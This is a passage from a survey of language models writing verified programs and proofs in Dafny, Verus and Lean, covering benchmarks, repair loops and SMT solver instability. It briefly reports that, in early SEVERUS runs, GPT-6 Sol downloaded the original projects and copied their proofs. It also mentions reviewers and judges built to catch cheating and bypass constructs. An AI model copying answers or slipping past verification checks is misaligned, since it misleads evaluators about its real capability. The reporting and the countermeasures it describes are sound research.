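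One version of the 14-billion-parameter model learned from explanations of the errors in failed attempts as well as from correct solutions. It did slightly worse on the first attempt than the version trained without explanations, but better after five. The best result came from using the version without explanations for the first three attempts and the other version for the last two. This suggests that using feedback is partly a separate skill from writing a proof, and that models can learn it.

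### AxDafny

AxDafny, which Breen and colleagues presented in June 2026, uses newer models and no library of hints. It has three parts:

- The **proposer** is a language model that writes a complete Dafny file.
- The **reviewer** checks that the original specification is still there and that the file contains no bypass constructs, and then runs Dafny. A second language model looks for subtler ways of cheating. Any objection goes back to the proposer.
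- The **memory** contains the last attempt and its feedback in full, along with notes on all the earlier attempts. A language model rewrites the notes after each round.

The loop can run for up to 20 attempts per program. On DafnyBench, most of the improvement came in the first five.

With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5.5 verified 54.1% of DafnyBench in one attempt and 85.3% with AxDafny. Medium effort raised the one-attempt rate by only half a percentage point but the AxDafny rate by 3.6 points, perhaps because the extra reasoning helped the model use the errors the verifier reported.

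Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny specifications, for which the model has to write the program as well as its proof:

| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13% | 75% |
| Medium | 100 | 14% | 52% |
| Hard | 50 | 4% | 28% |
| All | 250 | 11.6% | 56.4% |

On these problems, later attempts continued to help for longer than they did on DafnyBench.

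The paper does not name the model behind the AxDafny column, but it is probably GPT-5.5 at the low setting, which had the same 75% score on the easy problems in a separate comparison. In that comparison, GPT-5.5 at the medium setting verified 86% of the easy problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77% and Claude Opus 4.5 52%. The overall figure of 56.4% may therefore understate what AxDafny can do with a better setting. The table also compares results from up to 20 attempts with results from one.

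### The DafnyBench record

The main published scores on DafnyBench come from different models with different numbers of attempts:

| System | Model | Attempts per program | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench's own loop (2024) | Claude 3 Opus | Up to 10 | 68.0% |
| The same kind of loop (2025) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 10 | 89.2% |
| The same kind of loop (2025) | Seven models combined | Up to 10 per model | 96.8% |
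| DafnyPro (2026) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 10 | 86.2% |
| No loop (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 68.5% |
| AxDafny (2026) | GPT-5.5, medium | Up to 20 | 88.9% |
| AxDafny (2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to 20 | 92.7% |

The two results from 2025 come from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), whose summary reports progress "from 68% to 96%" in a year. The 96% is the share of programs that at least one of seven models verified, with up to 70 attempts per program across the models. No single model reached 96%. Some models also ran on only part of the benchmark, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (437 of the 782 programs) and GLM-4.5 (278).

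Combining models is a legitimate method because the verifier can identify whichever answer is correct. An engineer could run all seven and keep the proof that passes. However, the combined score isn't comparable to a score for one model.

Breen and colleagues omit the 96% from their list of earlier results without giving a reason, and they do not cite the vericoding paper. The difference in counting would justify omitting that combined score, but not Claude Opus 4.1's 89.2%, which is a single model's score on all 782 programs. They describe AxDafny as 6.5 points ahead of the strongest previous result, DafnyPro's 86.2%, but it leads Claude Opus 4.1 by only 3.5 points.

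Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89.2% with a simple loop that had no pruning, expert hints or memory of lessons. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the design of the loop. Small differences between these scores mean little, though, because Bursuc and colleagues used the original benchmark, while Banerjee and colleagues had repaired the files that did not compile. Bursuc and colleagues also used the benchmark's original checks for altered programs, which Banerjee and colleagues say miss some cases.

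### Repair or a fresh start?

None of these scores shows how much of a loop's success comes from the feedback. Measuring that requires comparing the loop with the same number of independent attempts by the same model.

GPT-5.5's 11.6% on the competition problems shows how little a single-attempt score reveals. If the model had the same 11.6% chance of solving every problem, 20 independent attempts would be expected to solve

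1 − (1 − 0.116)²⁰ ≈ 91.5%

of them. But if it always solved the same 11.6% of problems and never solved the rest, 20 attempts would still solve only 11.6%. The true figure for independent sampling must lie somewhere in this range, and so does AxDafny's 56.4%. The published numbers therefore do not show that AxDafny did better than independent sampling would have done, although some of these problems are so hard that the upper figure is unrealistic.

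*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares repair loops of various lengths with independent attempts, keeping the total number of attempts equal. For example, it compares 15 independent attempts with one attempt followed by up to 14 repairs. Its benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, and the model has to write both the code and the proof. For the one model tested this way, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, repair was not significantly better than independent attempts, and long loops were often worse. The model usually stopped improving after about three rounds, when it had fixed the simple syntax errors and had to deal with failed proofs.

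In Dafny, a single 15-round feedback loop produced a verified program for 21% of the problems on average, while ten separate loops, each started from scratch, did so for 44%.

Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, continued to improve over 15 rounds, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled. It fixed most of its syntax and type errors in the first few rounds and then worked on the invariants and assertions. We would expect this from a model that can use the feedback, but the main results do not compare the 15 rounds with an equal number of independent attempts. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can repair their own proofs effectively and that current open models cannot, but their evidence is better for the claim about open models.

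Laurel's tests give some evidence that feedback helps, even with an older model. GPT-4o's success rate roughly doubled when it also saw the new error message after a failed attempt. A placeholder without any error message helped even more, so useful information does not have to come from the verifier.

A repair loop can also limit a model's progress. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that a model may get stuck on a bad approach because each revision starts from the previous attempt. They did not test this, but it would explain why GPT-OSS-120B gained so much from starting again. For a model that stops improving early, it makes sense to allow a few rounds of repair and then start over with an empty history. A longer loop may be worthwhile for a stronger model, particularly when it has to write the program as well as the proof.

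## Does the method scale to large programs?

Most of the scores so far come from short programs. The average VerusBench task, for example, is 52 lines long, including the proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 functions from verified operating systems, storage systems and similar projects. A function and everything it depends on together average 954 lines, more than half of them specification.

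Larger programs are harder to verify because the model has to find a longer chain of lemmas and the solver has to pick out the few facts it needs from a much larger file. As a result, the solver can fail on a provable statement, even one it proved earlier.

### Proofs that break after a harmless change

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) report in *Mariposa* that renaming a variable can make a verified procedure take orders of magnitude longer to verify, or fail altogether, even though the change should make no difference to the proof. Verification engineers call this instability. The developers of Komodo, a verified security hypervisor, described it as "the most frustrating recurring problem".

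Verification can be unstable because Z3 must repeatedly choose which case to try next and which quantified fact to instantiate. Its choices can depend on details with no logical meaning, such as the order of the formulas, the names in them and a random seed. A bad choice wastes little time in a small query. In a large one, it can lead into a part of the search where each quantifier instance triggers more instances, and the time may run out before Z3 gets back to the short proof. Every extra fact in the file creates more opportunities for this. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes 78% of the instability in existing verification queries to irrelevant context.

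The Mariposa tool measures instability by changing a query without changing its meaning. It shuffles the formulas, renames the symbols or gives Z3 a different seed, and makes 60 variants of each kind. Z3 has 60 seconds to prove each variant. A query is stable if Z3 proves at least 95% of the variants, unsolvable if it proves fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. It is also unstable if the three kinds of change lead to different verdicts. Mariposa does not classify a query as unstable if its successful variants take 48 seconds or more on average, to avoid counting queries that are merely slow.

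Zhou and colleagues tested 17,043 queries from six finished projects and found that 2.6% were unstable with the Z3 release of January 2023. The rate was highest in the Dafny version of Komodo, where 103 of 2,054 queries (5.0%) were unstable. Even a small share of unstable queries matters, because a project verifies only if every query succeeds. If each of the 103 queries had an independent 90% chance of still succeeding after a solver upgrade, the chance that all of them would succeed is 0.9¹⁰³, or about 1 in 50,000. Instability is probably more common in unfinished projects, because developers fix the most troublesome proofs before they publish.

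All the Dafny projects were less stable with newer versions of Z3 than with the version their developers had used. Across the six projects, 285 queries were stable in version 4.8.5 but unstable in version 4.8.8, released 11 months later. Z3's developers made 1,453 changes to the code between those versions, and two small ones accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Both affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement. The developers have since merged a fix.

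The share of unstable queries hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues raised the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds. The way people write proofs seems to matter more. In vWasm, a compiler verified in F*, only 4 of 1,755 queries were unstable. Its developers had switched off the nonlinear arithmetic solver, limited the unfolding of recursive functions, kept few general facts in scope and chosen triggers by hand. In a version of Komodo restricted to decidable logic, 0.5% of queries were unstable, compared with 4.3% for the corresponding parts of the Dafny version.

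Verus, which gives the solver fewer facts by default, seems less prone to instability. Bai and colleagues ran Mariposa on four Verus projects and found that adding facts made most of them slightly less stable. In one project, the key-value store IronKV, no setting made more than one of the 363 queries unstable.

Harder queries may be less stable in general. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) timed two solvers on 60,000 shuffled versions of queries from other kinds of software analysis and from a solver competition. Between 0 and 29% of the original queries were unstable, depending on the category and the solver. The 29% is for Z3 on queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them, so it is weak evidence about a typical Dafny proof. Among the queries that a solver always finished, the slower ones also varied more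 relative to their average time.

In a repair loop, instability means that Dafny may reject a correct proof because of the order of the lemmas in the file, and that a proof it accepts today may need another repair after the next upgrade.

### Thirty-seven algorithms in Dafny

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify 37 published algorithms, most of them graph algorithms. They had the model deal with difficulties with the solver as well as the mathematics. The resulting 74,539 lines of Dafny include more than 2,300 lemmas, and all of the code verifies in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

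The hardest of the 37 was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which determines whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices. The contract describes this property in terms of separating the graph, but the algorithm runs a depth-first search and compares numbers it assigned to the vertices along the way, without trying any removals. The proof has to connect these two very different descriptions of the graph, and it takes 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas. As far as Wesselink and colleagues know, it is the first machine-checked proof of this algorithm.

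For each algorithm, Claude first turns the published description into pseudocode and a contract. A person reviews both and locks them so Claude cannot change what it has to prove. Claude then generates Dafny and Python versions, tests the Python one on random inputs and starts on the proof.

### Testing an invariant before proving it

A failed proof looks much the same whether a statement is false or just hard to prove, so Claude first tests each loop invariant on random runs of the Python program. For example, the loop from the discussion of Lemur starts with x = 0 and adds 4 on each pass. Suppose the proposed invariant is that x is never 30.

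The first test checks whether the invariant is true in the states the program reaches. Here x takes the values 0, 4, 8 and so on, so the invariant passes.

The second test checks whether the invariant is strong enough for induction. It takes a state from a real run, such as x = 24, and changes it slightly, to x = 26. The invariant still holds because 26 is not 30. But one pass through the loop turns 26 into 30, which violates the invariant. No real run reaches 26, but the invariant does not rule it out, so Dafny could not prove that the loop preserves the invariant.

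Claude might then add a clause saying that x is a multiple of 4. The test now discards x = 26, which violates the new clause. The third test removes one clause at a time and repeats the second test. The counterexample comes back when the clause about multiples of 4 is removed, so that clause seems necessary. Without the clause about 30, no counterexample appears, since 30 is not a multiple of 4 anyway.

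These tests can only find counterexamples, not prove anything, but they take much less computation than a failed proof attempt. The counterexamples come from running the program, not from Z3 as in ExVerus.

Claude runs the tests again on conditions that still fail after every attempt to make them easier for the solver. Wesselink and colleagues describe seven such failures, and the statement was false in all seven.

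### Giving the solver less

Helper assertions give the solver additional facts. In these larger proofs, the solver often already had the facts it needed, but among too many others. Wesselink and colleagues found that in those cases, reorganising the proof worked better than adding more facts.

One remedy is to split the proof into small lemmas. Dafny checks each lemma separately, with only the facts that the lemma mentions. A simple fact about the size of a set can take Z3 as long as a hard proof when it comes up in the middle of a large method. As a separate lemma, it takes almost no time to prove, and the method can use it with a single call.

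Another remedy is to hide definitions. Dafny allows this with the keyword `opaque`, as in this small example:

```
opaque predicate AllPositive(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i | 0 <= i < |s| :: s[i] > 0
}

lemma AppendPositive(s: seq<int>, x: int)
  requires AllPositive(s) && x > 0
  ensures AllPositive(s + [x])
{
  reveal AllPositive();
}
```

A method that appends positive numbers to a sequence can maintain `AllPositive(s)` as a loop invariant by calling this lemma on each pass. Z3 cannot instantiate the `forall` inside `AllPositive` while checking the method, because the definition is hidden everywhere except in the lemma, which exposes it with `reveal`.

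In the largest methods, Claude hid the definitions used in the method's contract, its loop invariants and the contracts of everything the method called. The method's body then contained only code, bounds on variables and lemma calls. Hiding only some of the definitions often failed.

The Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm finds, for each node in a flow graph, the nodes that every path from the start must pass through to get there. With only some of the definitions hidden from Z3, 36 checks in the main method timed out, and Z3 used 2,098 million resource units. With all of them hidden, nothing timed out and Z3 used 144 million, about a fifteenth as much. Claude also added lemmas in the same redesign, and the number of conditions to prove in the main method fell from 644 to 271, so the saving came from the whole redesign and not just from hiding the remaining definitions.

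Wesselink and colleagues recorded 11 uses of this technique, all of which ended with a verified method. In three of the hardest cases, other approaches had already failed. They have not finished analysing their records, so the success rate may change.

The technique used most often was to check assertions separately instead of in Dafny's usual single batch. For one proof about the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of vertices that are all connected to each other, this reduced the solver's work from 113.2 million resource units to 5.2 million.

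But checking assertions separately can repeat work that they would share in a batch. When Claude tried separate checks on the main method of Borůvka's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, Z3 ran out of memory until Claude hid part of the context. Claude therefore has to measure how much work the solver does in each mode and choose between them for each definition. It develops proofs with separate checks, which show which assertions the solver fails to prove, and then reworks the proofs until the complete file verifies in Dafny's normal mode.

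Resource units make these comparisons possible, but according to Zhou and colleagues, the count can leave out some of the solver's work and is not consistent across solver versions. Wesselink and colleagues used the same version and fixed settings throughout, so their before-and-after figures are comparable. Because they used only one version, the figures do not show how the proofs would perform after a solver upgrade.

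### What people still did

People chose the algorithms, reviewed the pseudocode and the contracts, and decided when to change direction. Early on, they also suggested proof techniques and built new tools. Work on Borůvka's algorithm and two others stalled for weeks until the workflow could measure which conditions were using up the solver's resources.

Later, Claude needed much less help. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many vertices of a graph as possible, people only chose the problem and monitored progress. Claude wrote the contracts and the proof within a day, using a published Isabelle proof as a guide.

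Of the 37 algorithms, 19 went from a first specification to a verified program within a day, and 13 took a month or more. These times are in calendar days and include long periods when nobody was working on the algorithm. The shortest program, at 274 lines, took 55 days, while the triconnectivity test took 14. The times therefore reflect when the techniques became available more than how difficult the algorithms were.

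The proof of a related Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm, which splits a graph into its triconnected components, is still unfinished at 16,658 lines. At one point Claude went in circles while generating candidate facts. A discussion with a person led to the idea of drawing a graph of which facts depended on which others, and Claude had more success working up from the bottom of that graph.

The study is strong evidence that a model can manage very long proofs, but weaker evidence about large programs, because each project is a single algorithm and most of its Dafny code is proof. The algorithms are also well known, so the models had probably seen descriptions of them in training. The study included no comparison with human experts or a simpler workflow, so it is unclear how much each technique contributed.

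### Splitting the program

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) presents Prometheus, a system that temporarily splits up the program as well as the proof. The paper's running example is a program that finds the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. For [3, −5, 4, 1], the answer is 5, from the last two numbers. An outer loop goes through the possible starting points, and an inner loop extends the run from each starting point one number at a time.

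The inner loop needs three main invariants:

- Some run has the sum recorded as the best so far.
- No run from an earlier starting point has a larger sum.
- No run from the current starting point that the loop has already checked has a larger sum.

The inner loop has to maintain the second invariant only because it sits inside the outer loop. If the inner loop were a separate method, its contract could describe just the runs from one starting point, and the outer loop would rely on that contract.

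Prometheus splits a program into smaller parts, verifies them and then uses their proofs to construct a proof of the original program. It also breaks difficult lemmas into smaller ones. It verified 86% of the tasks in a collection of non-trivial programs, compared with 68% for a baseline. On tasks with complex specifications, the rate rose from 30% to 69%. On the most complex programs, it rose from 25% to 87%, but Prometheus was also given proof outlines for these.

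### Systems code in Verus

The functions in VeruSAGE-Bench come from eight verified Rust systems. Their proofs are very different from those in the older benchmarks, averaging only one line of loop invariants but 2.6 helper lemmas per task. The model gets a single file with all the necessary definitions and no proofs. If the original proof used lemmas, the file keeps their statements, and the model may use these lemmas without proving them.

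These are the results when each model worked in a general coding agent that could run Verus as often as it liked:

| Model | Functions proved | Average cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 | 3.3 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 3.7 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 | 7.2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 | 15.3 minutes |

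Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct proof at the first attempt for only 3% of the tasks. VeruSAGE, a system with more than 16 specialised components for different kinds of proof problem, helped the weaker models but not the stronger ones. It raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% and lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. VeruSAGE stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes, which may explain part of the difference.

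Memorised proofs probably do not explain the high scores. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the functions in one of the projects, an operating system called Atmosphere, which was not public when the researchers received its code in November 2025.

The lemma statements reveal much of the proof, since someone has already worked out how to break it up. Yang and colleagues therefore removed them from the 460 tasks that had them. Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. Without the lemma statements, Opus 4.5 used an average of $52 and 31 minutes per task.

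The hardest code came from Anvil, a project that verifies controllers for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of computers. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the Anvil controller tasks, at an average cost of $96, and one failed task cost more than $500. These proofs often need an invariant much stronger than the property itself, because the property alone cannot be proved by induction (like "x is never 30" in the loop above).

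The models' proofs were also longer than the human ones. Sonnet 4.5 added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the experts. The model often failed to identify which facts the solver could prove unaided, so it stated them all. In one proof of about 20 lines, 16 were unnecessary. Because irrelevant context causes much instability, such proofs may also be more fragile, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

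### Finding the right definitions

In a real project, the definitions and lemmas are spread over many files. KVerus addresses this by following references from the target function and searching for useful lemmas. Liu and colleagues tested it on 359 tasks from three multi-file projects, using Claude Sonnet 4 with up to ten revisions. KVerus solved 183 tasks (51.0%), while a plain repair loop with the same model and revision limit solved 16 (4.5%). For both, a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded.

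The baseline had no access to definitions in other files, which may explain most of the gap. An agent that can search the files itself would be a stronger baseline. In CortenMM, the memory-management module of the Asterinas kernel, KVerus solved 52 of 166 tasks. It solved 10 without the related definitions and 7 without the lemma search.

Changes to the verifier add more work. The CortenMM developers had to adapt their proofs to new versions of Verus eight times in six months. When Verus began to require explicit termination measures, older examples in prompts became misleading. AutoVerus solved 234 of 313 tasks with the March 2025 release of Verus, but only 178 with the August release. KVerus, which looks up current documentation, solved 254 with the March release, 217 with a release in between, and 251 with the August release.

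### Taking the lemmas away one by one

*SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) presents SeVerus, a benchmark method that measures how much of an existing proof an agent can rebuild. The method takes a verified function or theorem and creates a series of levels, called a quest. Level 1 removes the proof of one lemma. Higher levels remove more proofs and then the lemma statements themselves, until only the target and its specification remain. For a short function that checks whether a list is sorted and no value appears more than twice, the original proof used 17 lemmas and the quest has 24 levels.

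Six Verus projects produced 819 quests with 10,095 levels. Silva and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna on 60 of the quests, including the longest from each project. Each attempt had a limit of $5 and four hours. A level counted as reliably solved if the agent was estimated to succeed there more often than it failed. The results for Sol were:

| Project | Quests solved at the final level | Levels in the sample | Levels solved reliably |
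|---|---|---|---|
| Vest (data formats) | 10 of 10 | 68 | 100% |
| IronKV (key-value store) | 10 of 10 | 82 | 100% |
| PMemLog (storage log) | 10 of 10 | 157 | 100% |
| NRKernel (page tables) | 5 of 10 | 968 | 22% |
| TLA-RS (distributed protocols) | 8 of 10 | 528 | 67% |
| Anvil (cluster controllers) | 9 of 10 | 981 | 11% |
| All | 52 of 60 | 2,784 | 35% |

The two totals seem to conflict because a few long quests contain most of the levels. One Anvil theorem accounts for 894 of them. It states that four controllers sharing a cluster are safe and eventually settle into a stable state, and its original proof uses 655 lemmas. Sol was reliable only up to level 23. Without this theorem, Sol's overall share would be about 51%.

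Sol finished every quest with fewer than 50 levels, and the eight it failed to finish all had at least 86. Its success rate also fell as the number of missing lemmas it had to rebuild grew, from about 95% when there were few to 21% when there were 64 or more.

Of Sol's 107 failed attempts, 88 ended when the $5 budget ran out. Luna never reached that limit. It usually stopped on its own, sometimes in the middle of a plan and sometimes because it had wrongly decided that the task was impossible. Luna still finished 49 of the 60 quests, for about a fifth of Sol's total cost. These results show what the agents could do for $5, and they could probably do more with a larger budget.

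When Sol succeeded without the original lemmas, it seldom recreated them. In 200 tasks with deleted lemmas, it restated at least one in 15%, invented entirely different lemmas in 53%, and needed no new ones in 32%. In 11 attempts during an early round of tests, Sol downloaded the original projects and copied their proofs, so Silva and colleagues discarded that round and cut off internet access.

### Concurrent programs

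Programs with several threads need a different kind of proof, because one thread can change shared data while another is using it. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) created 75 tasks from verified concurrent code, each with a small part of the proof missing. For 17 of the source modules, they also removed all the selected parts at once. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four coding agents with a limit of 20 minutes per task. The agents repaired 75–85% of the individual gaps but only 29–47% of the 17 modules.

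Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that coordinating several repairs is harder than making them separately. But much of the difference in success rates could arise even if the repairs were independent. The modules average about four gaps each, and an agent with an independent 80% chance of repairing each gap would repair all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The agent also had the same 20 minutes for a whole module as for a single gap.

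## Do models do better when the solver does more of the proof?

Dafny and Verus leave much of each proof to the SMT solver Z3. In an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, the author has to produce a complete proof, and a small kernel checks every step. Lean has tactics, which are commands that generate proof steps, but the author still has to choose and order them. Lean therefore seems harder for a model, and models usually do worse in it on benchmarks of verified programming, though it is less clear that the solver is the reason.

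### One problem, two proofs

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be simplified, meaning that the greatest common divisor of its numerator and denominator is always 1. Bakšys and colleagues present a Dafny proof of this alongside a Lean proof.

The Dafny proof is empty. Z3 needs only the statement and a file of basic facts about functions such as gcd.

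The Lean proof comes from Seed-Prover, an AI system built for Lean, and follows Euclid's algorithm:

```
gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3)
  = gcd(7n + 1, 14n + 3)    because 21n + 4 = (7n + 1) + (14n + 3)
  = gcd(7n + 1, 1)          because 14n + 3 = 1 + 2(7n + 1)
  = 1
```

For n = 2, the numbers are 46 and 31. Subtracting 31 from 46 leaves 15, and subtracting 15 twice from 31 leaves 1.

Each of these lines takes several commands in Lean. For the first, the proof states the equation on the right and proves it with the `ring` tactic. It then points Lean to the first argument of gcd, rewrites it using the equation, and cites a library theorem that adding a multiple of one argument to the other doesn't change the gcd. Then it swaps the arguments and does the same for the second line. The last step cites the theorem that the gcd of 1 and any number is 1.

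A person could write a shorter Lean proof by noting that 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1, so any common divisor of 14n + 3 and 21n + 4 also divides 1. But a Lean author still has to find such an argument and write it out, while Z3 finds one for the Dafny user without showing what it is.

### What Dafny proves on its own

The problem belongs to miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems from mathematics competitions and undergraduate courses. Bakšys and colleagues translated all of them from Lean into Dafny. Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%) with empty proofs and a 30-second limit. `grind`, Lean's most powerful general-purpose tactic, proved 79 of the Lean versions (32.4%). Both tools proved the same 67 problems, Dafny alone proved another 28, and `grind` alone proved another 12.

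Language models then wrote proofs for the rest, with four attempts per problem and up to three corrections in each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the total from 95 problems, which needed no model, to 153 (62.7%). It therefore proved 58 of the 149 problems that Dafny could not prove alone, or 39%. Dafny's own proofs make up a larger share of the weaker models' scores. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scored 43.4% but added only 11 problems.

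Some of the models' contributions were very small. One problem was to prove that if p and q are primes between 4 and 18, then pq − (p + q) cannot be 194. Adding 1 to both sides gives the equivalent claim that (p − 1)(q − 1) cannot be 195. Qwen 3 Coder 30B wrote six assertions, one that 195 is odd and five that the possible values of p − 1 and q − 1 (4, 6, 10, 12 and 16) are even. Dafny completed the rest of the proof.

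Other problems needed a real idea. An IMO problem from 1964 asks for a proof that, for the sides a, b and c of a triangle,

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

Claude Sonnet 4 introduced a helper lemma, which implies that the right-hand side minus the left-hand side equals

½[(a − b)²(a + b − c) + (b − c)²(b + c − a) + (c − a)²(c + a − b)]

Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so none of these products can be negative. For sides 2, 2 and 1, the original inequality is 11 ≤ 12, and the formula gives their difference, 1.

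The inequality was easy once the model had the identity, but much of its Dafny file multiplies out the identity term by term, because Z3 is weak at nonlinear arithmetic. Lean's `ring` tactic is designed for such identities and should prove this one in one step. So Dafny does not automate more than Lean in every kind of proof.

### The benchmark's axioms

Dafny has no built-in gcd or logarithm, so Bakšys and colleagues supplied 81 definitions as axioms. The basic logarithm, for example, appears only as a function that is negative between 0 and 1, zero at 1 and positive above 1. A second file contains 174 standard lemmas, 160 of which Dafny originally accepted without proof. The researchers later had Dafny check proofs of 128 of those 160. An empty proof was enough for 58, and a language model wrote proofs for the other 70.

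If any of the remaining axioms were false, Dafny could verify false theorems. The axioms also affect how hard the problems are. The researchers chose the lemmas by looking at what proof attempts needed, which makes the problems easier to prove in Dafny. But the lemma file has only 938 lines, compared with about two million in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The models failed on some problems because a necessary fact was missing.

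Dafny proved 201 of the test and validation problems with empty proofs. Of those proofs, 142 still work without the file of definitions, so the axioms do not explain most of Dafny's success. The gcd problem is not among the 142 because its statement needs the definition of gcd.

### Programs in three languages

For programs, the best-known comparison is the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues from September 2025. They use "vericoding" for the task of writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. Nine models had five attempts at most tasks, with the verifier's errors after each failure:

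| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The tasks differ between the languages, which weakens the first column as evidence that models find Dafny easier, though people often cite it for that. The benchmark combines several sources, and a language model translated many of the specifications from one language to another. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had a specification that was too weak and another 15% had a poor translation.

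At least one model solved 93% of the HumanEval problems in Dafny, where the solver does more of the proof, and 8% in Lean. The gap suggests that the solver's help can matter a lot, but the two percentages are for different specifications of the same problems, because the Lean specifications come from CLEVER, a separate benchmark.

The results by source also cast doubt on the gap between Verus and Lean. Tasks from two of the largest sources, DafnyBench and a set of programming problems called APPS, were translated from Dafny into both languages. The models together solved 34.8% of the DafnyBench tasks in Verus and 34.1% in Lean. For APPS, the rates were 38.8% and 38.5%. Lean's lower total comes largely from other sources, especially 603 tasks based on the NumPy library. In Lean, those tasks use a new feature for reasoning about programs with loops and variables, and the models solved only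 7.6% of them. Without them, Lean's total would be about 33%.

Dafny's lead is more consistent. It is at least 18 percentage points over both other languages on every source.

### Seventy-seven matched algorithms

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri to remove the mismatch. Experts wrote the specifications of its 77 algorithms by hand so that the preconditions, postconditions and definitions mean the same thing in all three languages.

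The same contract requires different proof work in each language. One example is a program that takes a sorted list and a target, and returns the first position whose entry is at least as large as the target. The Dafny version needs three loop invariants and one assertion. The Verus version also needs a termination measure, conversions between machine integers and mathematical ones, and an assertion that compares two list entries directly. The Lean version uses a recursive function instead of a loop. The function returns the position together with proofs of three facts about it, and each recursive call must include a proof that the search so far has found only entries smaller than the target.

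After the verifier accepts a solution, a language model judges whether the program is the algorithm that the task asked for. This catches cheating and also programs that meet the contract in an easier way, such as a bubble sort in place of a merge sort. The table gives the final score, with the verifier's own acceptance rate in brackets:

| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
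| Gemini 3 Flash | One loop of 15 rounds | 40.3% (55.8%) | 24.7% (26.0%) | 7.8% (9.1%) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | One loop of 8 rounds | 42.9% (49.4%) | 11.7% (14.3%) | 11.7% (23.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ten loops of 15 rounds | 28.6% (44.2%) | 10.4% (13.0%) | 14.3% (26.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Ten loops of 15 rounds | 29.9% (32.5%) | 13.0% (13.0%) | 6.5% (6.5%) |

Every model did best in Dafny, but the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model. Gemini, whose results appear in the paper's summary, did better in Verus than in Lean, while GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, added in the revised version of the paper, solved nine problems in each. With only 77 problems, some of these differences are just three or four programs.

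Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a contract written to mean the same thing in every language may be unnatural in Lean. An experienced Lean user might choose definitions that make the proof easier, but the benchmark does not allow that.

### Possible reasons for Dafny's lead

Automation probably accounts for part of the lead, because the model has less text to get right if Z3 fills in the routine steps. But the solver alone can't explain why GPT-5.3 Codex solved 33 of the AlgoVeri problems in Dafny and only nine in Verus, since Verus also uses Z3.

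Part of the difference may come from how the two tools use Z3, since Verus gives it fewer facts by default. Dafny also has integers with no upper limit and manages memory automatically, while a Verus program has to deal with overflow and with Rust's rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data. Gemini was still making many syntax and type errors in Verus after 15 rounds. This problem may be temporary, since Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the functions in VeruSAGE-Bench, although models write only the proofs in that benchmark, not the programs.

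Training data could matter as much as automation. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did poorly in Lean because most of the Lean they had seen was mathematics. On the mathematics problems in miniF2F, Bakšys and colleagues found that Qwen and GPT-OSS models had trouble with Dafny instead, often confusing its syntax with Lean's.

Dafny's automation has not put it ahead of Lean in mathematics. The AI system HILBERT solves 99.2% of miniF2F in Lean, while Claude Opus 4.6 solves 62.7% in Dafny. These results are not directly comparable, because HILBERT is an elaborate system built for Lean and Opus had at most 16 tries at each problem. Still, they show that Dafny's lead over Lean when proofs are left empty is small compared with the gains from specialised work on Lean.

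Lean's large library, Mathlib, saves a model from having to prove standard facts, but the model has to know what the library contains. In AlgoVeri, Gemini often cited Lean theorems that do not exist and misapplied some real ones. A Dafny user can often leave a standard fact about sequences or arithmetic to the solver without knowing its name.

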